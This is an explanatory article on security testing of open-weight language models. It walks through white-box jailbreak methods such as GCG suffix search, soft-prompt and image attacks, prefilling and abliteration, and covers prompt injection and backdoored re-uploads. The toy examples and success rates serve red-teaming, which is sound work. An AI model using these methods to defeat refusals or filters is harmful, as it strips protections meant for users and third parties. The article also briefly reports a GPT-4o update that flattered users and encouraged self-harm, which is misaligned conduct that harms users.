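# Security risks of open-weight language models: testing for them and limiting them

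## What an attacker gains when a model's weights are public

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers set during training. Together with a fairly short program that does the arithmetic, they make up the whole model. OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are open-weight models. The providers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on their own servers. Outsiders can use these models only through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send text and get text back.

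The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's measurements, put the average gap at four months in May 2026 and the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, also says that open models can be hosted privately without sending data to a provider, adapted to a particular task, and relied on as a base that no provider can change or withdraw. Whether these benefits justify a given release is a separate question.

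A developer about to publish a model's weights, an evaluator judging the model, and a company building a product on it all have to assess its security. They need to know what someone with the weights can do that someone typing into a chat window cannot. Most of the answer follows from how a model computes its next word.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each input token, a vector of numbers representing it. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the most widely used design, each layer adds to the vector at every position the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on that position alone. Researchers call the vectors between layers hidden states or activations.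 The model uses the last of these to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

In a simplified example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model that receives the text "So long and thanks for" gives the next token a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 "the", 0.15 "your" and 0.08 "that". The program that runs the model draws a token according to these odds, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model continues whatever text it receives, including text it did not produce. Someone who controls the program can therefore write the first words of the answer and have the model continue from there, which practitioners call prefilling.

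Loss measures how far the model is from producing a chosen output. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the correct next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1. During training, the developer adjusts the weights, including the embeddings, to reduce the average loss over enormous amounts of text.

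### One gradient, two uses

To adjust a model's billions of weights, the developer needs to know how much the loss would change in response to a small change in each weight. This rate of change is called a slope, and the list of slopes for all the weights is the gradient. Testing the weights one at a time would take billions of runs, but backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass. It starts from the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying slopes together using the chain rule of calculus.

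An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how to change its input to reduce a loss, using the same mathematics and more or less the same software as training. Consider a toy model with one weight *w* and one input *x* that computes *h* = *w* · *x*, with a loss of *h*². If *w* = 3 and *x* = 1, then *h* is 3 and the loss is 9. The slope of the loss with respect to *h* is 2*h* = 6. Multiplying this by *x* gives the slope for the weight, 6, and multiplying it by *w* gives the slope for the input, 18. Training uses the slope for the weight to move the weight downhill while the input stays fixed, whereas an attacker keeps the weight fixed and uses the slope for the input to move the input downhill.

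With a real model, an evaluator can try this on a harmless target. Suppose a test model has learned to turn down requests for poems about geese. The evaluator adds some tokens to the request and defines the loss as

L = −log p("Sure, here is a poem about geese" | request + added tokens)

and then looks for added tokens that make L small. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set up the problem in this form. They aim only at the opening of the answer because a model that has begun by agreeing will usually go on to deliver. They also have the opening repeat the request, since a bare "Sure" is too easy a target: added text that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would produce it too.

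An attacker can't change text gradually, the way they can adjust an image's pixels, because each position must hold a token from the vocabulary. For each position, the gradient gives a linear estimate of how the loss would change if each vocabulary entry replaced the current token. These estimates are rough, so the attacker has to check promising replacements by running the model. Search algorithms for adversarial suffixes differ mainly in how they do this.

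An ordinary API customer cannot do any of this, because the backward pass needs the weights and the activations of every layer, and the customer receives neither.

### What refusal training leaves in place

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Instruction tuning continues this next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, the developer trains the model towards continuations that have been marked as better, usually by people. Refusals come from the later stages. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes safety alignment as fine-tuning (further training) on harmful queries paired with refusals. On their account, the model learns to associate refusal with cues in those queries, and it also refuses innocent requests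 because some of the cues are harmless in themselves.

Most of the knowledge behind an answer that a model refuses to give comes from pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at that stage and that it is hard to remove afterwards.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether information a model refuses to give can be read from its hidden states. They gave three small open models the bland phrase "This document describes" followed by a subject, such as an occupation or a country, and recorded the hidden states. They also used jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, to extract numerical answers to questions such as a country's average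 IQ. Then they fitted a linear regression from the hidden states to the answers. For the largest model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers at around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. The correlations were weaker for the two smaller models. Regressions fitted on the base model, before any refusal training, often worked on the finished model too, though much less reliably for political figures and invented names.

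That is decent evidence that refusal training hides information without erasing it. But the questions were about contested social matters that mostly have no true answer, and the jailbreak may have led the models to make some answers up. A result about average IQs also doesn't measure what a model retains about, for instance, pathogens. Still, the result fits what testers see in practice. The UK AI Security Institute found that V4-Pro occasionally refused its cyber tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering, and that testers could get past the refusals with a few repeat attempts, without changing the weights.

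### Degrees of access

Security researchers sort attackers by what they can see and change. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it. An attacker who downloads a model's weights has white-box access.

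| Can the attacker... | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box, on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| see gradients? | No | No | Yes |
| see activations? | No | Only if the provider exposes them | Yes |
| see token probabilities? | No | Often; a common form of extra signal | Yes |
| fix the start of an answer? | Only if the API accepts a partly written answer | Only if the API accepts a partly written answer | Yes |
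| edit the weights? | No | Only indirectly, through a fine-tuning service | Yes |
| try without limit or record? | No; the provider can log, cap and ban | No; the provider can log, cap and ban | Yes |

Papers differ on what counts as black-box, grey-box or white-box access, so it helps to check which definitions a test report uses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, classify an attacker who sees token probabilities as black-box. Casper and colleagues (2024) limit fine-tuning to white-box access and its near equivalents. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with one's own loss function as white-box.

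The bottom row of the table depends more on having the weights than on being able to inspect them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor runs arbitrary computations on a model that stays on the developer's servers. The auditor can use gradients, but the developer can still log the activity and cut the connection. Once the weights are public, anyone can use gradients, and the developer can no longer log what they do or cut off their access.

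### What the developer gives up

The provider of a closed model has several defences outside the model. The 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues explains why these defences fail for open weights and gives six reasons why the risk is hard to manage.

Most obviously, an attacker can avoid external safeguards. Providers of closed models commonly run input and output filters that block harmful exchanges regardless of how the model would have answered. A developer can publish the same filters alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends publishing them. They guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and companies can build them into products.

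Safeguards inside the model last only slightly longer, because users can tamper with them. Fine-tuning can undo refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats any model's safeguards, so protections can only make the attack harder. They estimate that the attack may currently take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Closed models can be vulnerable too, since several of the demonstrations they cite used providers' own fine-tuning services.

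The third reason is that release is irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month at the time of writing. A developer can slow the spread by no longer offering the download, and can publish a patch or a safer successor, but these reach only the people who choose to install them.

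Releasing the weights also removes central monitoring. An API provider can ask customers who they are, watch for patterns of misuse, enforce a usage policy and close accounts. The developer of an open model doesn't see users' queries and has no accounts to close.

The remaining two reasons concern what happens after the first download. Open models pass through many hands, often in different jurisdictions, and each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model, they have a chance to secretly add harmful behaviour, and it becomes harder to tell who is accountable for it. Because use is so scattered, researchers also struggle to find out where a model has spread and what people do with it, so they have little evidence for weighing harms against benefits. Some misuse is still evident. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become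 the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Four situations

Attackers who have a model's weights differ considerably in their aims and means. Four cases should be considered separately, because a test or protection that matters in one can be useless in another.

An attacker can download a model and run it privately, at home or on rented hardware, to get help with something harmful. The attacker is the only user, and no one else is involved. The attacker does not need to know how to remove a model's refusals, because many "uncensored" models, versions with the safety training deliberately removed, are already available. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models on the hosting platform Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in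 cybercrime, counted 11,598 up to March 2025 among more than 700,000 models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The two counts used different methods, so the lower, later figure does not indicate a decline. In the 2025 study, the number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Download figures do not show how many people use these models for crime.

In the shared-base case, an outsider attacks someone else's product built on an open-weight model. For example, a company might build an email assistant on such a model and run it on its own servers. The outsider cannot see the company's instructions to the model, its filters or any fine-tuning, but can download the underlying model and study it at leisure. The attack may be a jailbreak, in which the user tries to make the product act against its designer's intent. It may also be a prompt injection, in which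 a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the assistant will read, turning it against its user. Nasr and colleagues give stolen private data, deleted files and unauthorised emails as typical results of prompt injection. An attacker may also exploit an open component other than the language model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that also handle images, notes that otherwise proprietary systems often contain reusable open components, such as the encoder that turns a picture into vectors, and that knowing one such component can be enough to mislead the whole system.

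An attacker can use an open model as a stand-in for a closed model whose weights they have never seen. They develop an input on the open model and send it to the closed one, hoping it works there too. Researchers call this transfer.

An attacker can also change a model's weights and circulate the altered copy for victims to download. Uncensored models are altered copies too, but most are openly labelled as uncensored. The dangerous kind for a product company passes as the original or a useful variant of it, and contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger). *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists possible attackers: a malicious maintainer, someone who has broken into a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the file between a mirror site and the user. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data or any view of the model in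 use, and the paper's smaller experiments ran on consumer hardware. The harm depends on the victim's system, particularly on which actions it lets the model trigger without further authorisation.

### Where gradient attacks earn their cost

Gradient attacks on the input matter most in the shared-base and stand-in cases, where the attacker can reach the target model only through its input. Prefilling an answer, editing a weight or switching off a filter on the attacker's own machine doesn't change the company's server. But the attacker can compute a string of text on that machine and put it into a chat window or an email, where it may have the same effect on the company's model if the two models are similar enough.

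The same attack is unnecessarily laborious for the owner of a private copy. In the setup of Zou and colleagues, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, producing a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps with 512 trial runs of the model at each, or 256,000 runs. Nasr and colleagues still regard gradient attacks on text as unreliable and generally recommend other methods. The owner can instead write the first words of the answer, remove the internal direction on which refusal depends (abliteration), fine-tune the model for little money, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. A developer who finds that a model withstands adversarial suffixes has therefore learned little about whether it would withstand this misuser. Someone who publishes an altered copy may well use gradients, but for ordinary training, to build the hidden behaviour into the weights.

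How much an open model's gradients help an outsider attack other models depends on whether the resulting attacks transfer, and transfer to closed models has become much less successful. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes built on open models succeeded in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested the same approach for prompt injection, using suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They worked in roughly 25 to 36% of cases on other Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes meant to work across many tasks succeeded in 7.7% of cases. These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the test counted only cases in which the suffix had already succeeded on Qwen3-4B.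 The 2023 and 2026 studies measured different things, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The Qwen result is most worrying for a company whose product is built on a public base model, because its model is at least as closely related to the attacker's copy as in that result. If the company runs the published weights unchanged, the attacker has the same model, and the only protection comes from the surrounding prompt and filters. Fine-tuning may help. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix attacks, found that suffixes built on a base model transferred much less well to versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *One Leak Away* (2025) takes the opposite view, that exposing the pretrained model increases the jailbreak risk of models fine-tuned from it. Attackers can also do better than a suffix tuned to one model, and *Snare*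 itself notes that newer attacks are designed to transfer from the start. A company that relies on its fine-tuning for protection would have to test the fine-tuned model with attacks built on the public base and designed to transfer.

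## Testing a model with inputs computed from its gradients

To run such a test, the company needs a way to find the attacking text. Tokens can't be changed gradually, so every swap moves the input a long way, often to where the gradient is no longer a good guide. Zou and colleagues write that earlier automatic searches struggled with this, and that some researchers had reported failing to find reliable attacks on language models by search at all. Their 2023 method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), has since become the usual point of comparison. Most of its parts come from work on much smaller models between 2017 and 2020.

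### From single letters to trigger phrases

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to estimate how replacing a letter in a text would change the model's loss. They attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. They wrote each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the entry for that letter and a 0 in the entry for every other letter of the alphabet. Replacing a letter moves the 1 to a different entry, so the estimated change in the loss is the slope for the new letter minus the slope for the old one. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for every letter at every position, whereas measuring each change exactly would take a separate run of the model.

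In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a P in a story about Soweto's centenary made the classifier switch its label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. Longer alterations were found with a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts going at once. With at most a tenth of the characters changed, this method made the classifier choose a wrong topic with 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

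HotFlip alters one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short string that would work in front of any text. They started with a filler such as "the the the", averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, and used it to estimate which words should replace the filler. Against a classifier of film reviews, they found three words that cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though they had barred words that express a sentiment, such as "awful". One word cut accuracy to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Once someone has found such a string, anyone can use it without any access to the model. Wallace and colleagues also found strings that led GPT-2, an early language model, to produce racist text after harmless user inputs.

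In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for the wording that best drew out what a model had learned, with no intention of attacking it. At each step they took one position in the prompt, used the gradient to shortlist tokens that might help, ran the model on each and kept the one that did best. Their best prompt for judging film reviews with RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, inserted "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. It classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, against 85.2% for a sensible prompt the researchers had written by hand, so text that no person would write can evidently steer a model better than text that makes sense.

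### One step of GCG

Suppose again that a test model refuses to write poems about geese. The evaluator leaves the request as it is and appends 20 filler tokens, for instance exclamation marks. The target is the opening "Sure, here is a poem about geese". If y₁ to y_H are the tokens of that opening, the loss is

L = −[log p(y₁ | request, suffix) + log p(y₂ | request, suffix, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | request, suffix, y₁ … y_H₋₁)]

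If the target had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model would produce the whole opening with a probability of 0.36, and the loss would be 1.02. The evaluator supplies the target along with the request, so a single run of the model gives all these probabilities without generating any text.

A backward pass then gives the slope of the loss for every entry of the one-hot vector at each suffix position, that is, for every token that could stand there. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAO-Attack* that this slope is the dot product of the gradient at the current embedding and the candidate token's embedding, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The lower this value, the further the loss should fall if the candidate replaces the current token.

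For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with two-number embeddings: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 1). The suffix currently holds a, and the gradient there is (2, −1). The scores are 2 for a, −1 for b and −3 for c. Subtracting the current token's score gives an estimated change in the loss of −3 for a swap to b and −5 for a swap to c, so c is the better choice on this estimate.

Now let the true loss for an embedding (x, y) be x² + (y − 0.5)², which has the gradient (2, −1) at a. The loss is 1.25 at a, 0.25 at b and 1.25 at c. The swap to c, which looked best, leaves the loss unchanged because it steps past the minimum to a point where the loss is just as high. The estimated decreases of 3 and 5 were impossible, since the loss starts at 1.25 and cannot go below zero.

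GCG therefore uses the scores only to make a shortlist. In the settings of Zou and colleagues, the evaluator keeps the 256 tokens with the lowest scores at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 candidate swaps. The evaluator draws 512 of these at random, applies each one separately to the current suffix, and runs the model on all 512 results. The one with the lowest true loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step begins by computing a new gradient. The published algorithm does not compare the new suffix with the one it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

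With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token, so testing them all would take 640,000 forward passes per step. GCG uses 512, about 1/1,250 as many, plus a forward and backward pass to compute the gradient.

To find one suffix that works for many requests, the evaluator adds up the gradients and losses for all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results when they started with one request and added the next only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

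### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chat models that are now long out of date. They also built AdvBench, a benchmark of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests.

In the stricter of Zou and colleagues' two tasks, the attack had to make the model output a given string exactly. GCG succeeded for 88% of 100 strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2. AutoPrompt, with the same number of trials per step, succeeded for 25% and 3%. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries 512 replacements there, while GCG spreads the 512 over all the positions. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it mattered.

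For harmful requests, an attack counted as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, and deciding this could require a person's judgement. Suffixes tailored to single requests succeeded for 99% of requests on Vicuna and 56% on Llama-2, compared with 95% and 45% for AutoPrompt. A single suffix built on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna, but only 35% on Llama-2.

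Results on Vicuna are a poor measure of a search's quality, since the older method broke the model almost as often. The Llama-2 results are more informative but rather odd, because the shared suffix did better on requests not used in the search than tailored suffixes did on the requests they were made for. Perhaps a suffix optimized for 25 requests is less able to fit the exact wording of one target opening without also producing the answer that should follow.

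### Skipping the tokens

Someone who runs the model does not have to search over tokens at all. The program normally looks up an embedding for each token, but its owner can feed in any vector. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, appended a few such vectors to a request and adjusted them directly, all at once, with the rule

new vector = old vector − α · sign(gradient)

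where α is a fixed step size and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, up or down. The model's weights stay as they are. In the toy example with α = 0.5, the first step moves from a to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25. The second moves to (0, 0.5), where it is zero. No token has that embedding, so no search over tokens could have found it.

Schwinn and colleagues optimised vectors for each harmful request and tested them on the model repeatedly during the optimisation. At least one try succeeded for every request on every model, except on Vicuna with a single added vector, where the success rate was 99.4%. This way of counting is generous, and success in one configuration was 68.5% when they counted only the first try that produced the target opening. They treated an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases, a test that nonsense would also pass. However,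 a toxicity classifier scored most models' answers as significantly more toxic under attack. The answers also became more predictable as text, so they were unlikely to be gibberish. When vectors were optimised on half of the requests, at least one try succeeded on nearly all the others. They also report that the attack needed less computation than fine-tuning the refusals away, with equal or higher success.

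This attack does not work through an API that accepts only text, because no string of characters turns into the vector (0, 0.5). It therefore does not help an outsider attack a company's product, and someone with a private copy of the model has easier options, such as writing the first words of the model's answer.

The attack is mainly useful to developers for finding out what a model still contains. Schwinn and colleagues tried it on a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to generate 55 questions about the books, checked them by hand, and optimised the vectors to make the model begin its answers with words that did not give the answers away. The attack recovered significantly more of the supposedly deleted knowledge than plain questions did. They were surprised to find that sampling many answers to each plain question, with a well-chosen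 amount of randomness, also recovered significantly more, and this method needs no gradients. A developer who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model before release should expect others to try both methods.

### Attacks through images

Many open models also accept pictures, and a continuous search can produce a picture that is given to the model as ordinary input. Pixel values are discrete, but the steps are small enough for an attacker to treat them as continuous. *Retention Score* (2024), a study of how easily attacks succeed against such models, reports that in 2023 Carlini and colleagues made a vision-language model differentiable from the raw pixels to the scores for the next token. An evaluator can then use the loss for "Sure, here is a poem about geese" to adjust the picture instead of the text.

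Image attacks usually use projected gradient descent. Each step changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss, then trims the total change to a fixed limit so that the picture still looks normal to a person. *JaiLIP* (2025), which proposes a less visible variant, reports that success depends largely on how much change the attacker allows. The result of an image attack is therefore hard to interpret unless that limit is reported.

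*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) calls the visual input a weak link because it is continuous and high-dimensional. In that study, a single image optimised only on a small set of derogatory sentences got a model to follow a wide range of harmful instructions and produce harmful output well beyond that subject. The greater freedom of image inputs also allows a simpler target. Zou and colleagues note that earlier attacks on models that accept images often needed to target only the first token of the answer, whereas a text suffix optimised to produce only "Sure" tends to override the request.

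An attacker may need access only to the vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into vectors, and not to the language model. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) adjusted a harmless-looking picture until its vectors matched those of forbidden content, and paired it with a generic text prompt that relied on the picture for its subject. A company that combines a public encoder such as CLIP with a language model is open to this attack even if it keeps the language model's weights private. If its product accepts uploaded pictures, testing only with text suffixes misses the input that is easier to attack.

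### Better targets and better swaps

Later work on text suffixes has changed nearly every part of GCG. One weakness is that the target covers only the opening of the response. A model can begin with "Sure, here is a poem about geese" and continue with "However, I can't write one", which gives a low loss and no poem. It can also produce the opening and then write about ducks. Xu and colleagues address these failures in two stages. In the first, the loss rewards the opening and penalises typical refusals after it, which they collect beforehand by querying the model. The second stage starts once the model produces the opening. The loss then penalises the model's current continuation, to push the search towards a different one. If refusals return for several steps in a row, the search goes back to the first stage.

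TAO-Attack also changes how the shortlist is chosen. GCG's dot product depends on both how well a swap points downhill and how far it goes. If the toy vocabulary had a fourth token, d = (0, 4), its score would be −4, the lowest of all, and GCG would put it at the top of the shortlist even though the true loss there is 12.25. TAO-Attack first ranks tokens by direction alone, using the cosine of the angle between the swap and the downhill direction. The cosine is 0.65 for d, 0.95 for b and 1 for c, so a shortlist of two would leave out d. The trial runs are still necessary because this ranking places c ahead of b, although c lies too far along the downhill direction.

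Xu and colleagues compared their method, TAO-Attack, with I-GCG, a 2025 refinement of GCG by Jia and colleagues that varies the target opening and can change several tokens in one step. They gave both methods the same starting filler and up to 1,000 steps per request. An answer counted as a success only if it contained no refusal phrase, passed a check by GPT-4 Turbo and then convinced a human reader. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, TAO-Attack succeeded for 92% of requests and needed 305 steps on average, while I-GCG succeeded for 68% and needed 604. The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat was harder to break, with success rates of 67% for TAO-Attack and 53% for I-GCG. On Mistral-7B, TAO-Attack reached 100% in 86 steps, and I-GCG reached 80% in 406. Both methods reached 100% on Qwen2.5-7B, TAO-Attack in 21 steps and I-GCG in 66.

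Xu and colleagues credit the new loss with most of the gain, but their own component tests leave this uncertain. Their starting point on Llama-2 was GCG with a target opening borrowed from I-GCG, in which the model admits that its answer is harmful. This succeeded for 55% of requests. Ranking by direction raised the figure to 65%, and dropping the admission while adding the penalty on refusals raised it to 100%. But when they put the admission back into the complete TAO-Attack, success fell to 65% again. A good part of the jump may therefore come from dropping an unhelpful target, which any evaluator can easily do with the original GCG.

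### Searching more widely

GCG keeps only the best suffix from each step and starts the next step from it. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes effort when the aim is one suffix for many requests, because the best suffix early on may not lead to the best result. Averaging the loss across requests also misleads the search. Requests that the suffix already unlocks still have a loss above zero, so the search keeps working on them and puts too little effort into harder ones.

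A method called BOSS splits the usual 500 steps into two stages. It makes ten independent runs of 30 steps, then continues four of the resulting suffixes for another 50 steps each. It chooses among suffixes first by how many of the training requests have a loss below a threshold, and then by a weighted sum of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the requests.

Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on 20 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark with its own trained judge, and tested them on 200, repeating each experiment three times. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, BOSS raised the success rate of GCG from 43.7% to 78.7% and of I-GCG from 29.8% to 66.8%. GCG reached 55.0% when they used the fuller criteria only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used them only for the final pick.

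The search for a GCG suffix took 195 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card, down from 471 minutes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the shorter time to the staged structure. The number of steps cannot explain it, because both searches make 500 updates.

The prompt template includes an explicit instruction to start the response with the target opening, so the rates measure the combined effect of the suffix and this instruction. For a second model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the gain ranged from 55 percentage points for I-GCG to one point for a third base method. These gains are hard to interpret because the standard deviations for that model are marked as placeholders.

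### Aiming at the refusal itself

All these searches work towards particular words in the output. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, aimed at the model's internal activations instead. They used a finding by Arditi and colleagues from 2024, that refusal in open chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones and subtract the second average from the first. If r is this direction and h the hidden state at some layer and position, the loss is

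L = (h · r / |r|)²

which is zero when the hidden state has no component along r. In the broadest version, they averaged this over all layers and positions. The search for tokens is otherwise the same as in GCG.

They ran each search for 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat and scored the results in several ways. The model's responses contained no refusal phrases for 91% of harmful requests with the broadest version, compared with 76% with ordinary GCG and 39% with no suffix. The success rate under the HarmBench judge was 1% for the broadest version, 0% for GCG and 4% for the best of the other versions. The suffixes mostly got the model to avoid its stock phrases without getting it to help. Removing the refusal direction inside the running model scored 62% under the same judge. The experiment therefore does not show that a loss on activations makes for a better attack, though 200 steps may have been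 too few.

Their second method, Soft-GCG, aims to make the search faster. It gives each suffix position a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, feeds the model the average of the embeddings weighted by those probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities by ordinary gradient descent. A mixture with a low loss may have a high loss once it is converted back to real tokens. In the toy vocabulary, an equal mixture of a and c gives (0, 0.5), where the loss is zero, but a and c each have a loss of 1.25. Zou and colleagues had tested two earlier methods that search in continuous space, and neither produced any of the exact strings. To reduce this risk, Soft-GCG gradually lowers a temperature setting during the search, which forces each position towards a single token before the search ends.

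Cakar and colleagues report that a Soft-GCG search took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, and had a higher success rate. They built only one suffix per configuration for the long runs and measured success by counting refusal phrases, a method that had overstated success in their other experiment. The speedup is probably real, but the success rate needs to be measured with a stricter judge.

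### What the tests cost and how newer models fare

For a model of around seven billion parameters, these tests take minutes to hours on one graphics card. Xu and colleagues measured 6.1 to 7.1 seconds per step for TAO-Attack, with up to 36 gigabytes of memory. It needed 243 steps on average in their component tests on Llama-2, or 25 to 29 minutes per request. A hundred separate requests would take one card about two days, whereas a shared suffix takes one longer search. Larger models need more computation because every trial runs the whole model.

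Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 150 steps on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, using 50 requests each from HarmBench and AdvBench. As scored by the HarmBench judge, the attack on Llama-3 succeeded for 28% of the requests from each benchmark. On Llama-2, it succeeded for 44% of the HarmBench requests and 54% of the AdvBench requests. The paper calls the models pretrained in one passage and safety-aligned in another, so it is unclear how much refusal training the attack had to overcome.

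The paper is mainly about a technique that saves computation by letting a model answer from an intermediate layer. When Llama-3 answered from layer 15 of 32, the attack's success rate fell to 4% on HarmBench and 2% on AdvBench, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 62% to 31%. On Llama-2, the attack's success rates at that layer were still 36% and 46%. A company that serves a model in a reduced form should test that form, since results for the full model may not apply to it.

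Several groups have by now run GCG on Llama-2-7B, which gives an idea of how far the figures depend on the set-up.

| Test of GCG on Llama-2-7B | Search | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 500 steps, one suffix per request | Reasonable attempt, partly by human judgement | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues | 500 steps, one suffix for 25 requests | Same, on 100 new requests | 84% |
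| Xu and colleagues | Recommended settings | Refusal phrases, then GPT-4 Turbo, then a person | 54% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 500 steps with 128 trials each, one suffix for 20 requests | HarmBench judge | 43.7% |
| Najmuldeen and Mousavi | 150 steps | HarmBench judge | 44% and 54% |
| Cakar and colleagues | 200 steps, one shared suffix | Refusal phrases | 76% |
| Cakar and colleagues | The same suffix | HarmBench judge | 0% |

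The requests also differ, so the table isolates a single cause only in the last two rows, where nothing but the judge changes. Readers can learn very little about a model from a GCG success rate reported without the number of steps and the judge.

Xu and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B, a newer model that can reason before it answers. They compared two methods, and the better one succeeded for all requests with reasoning switched off and for at least 90% with it switched on. One of the methods, TAO-Attack, needed an average of 30 steps with reasoning off and 79 with it on.

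Cakar and colleagues got very different results on Gemma 3, Google's family of open models from 2025, with 500 steps of Soft-GCG. Judged by whether responses contained refusal phrases, the attack succeeded for 57.7% of requests on the model with 1 billion parameters, 33.6% on the 4-billion model and 0% on the 12-billion model. It scored 100% on the smallest model (270 million parameters), but only because that model had become incoherent. They did not test the 27-billion model.

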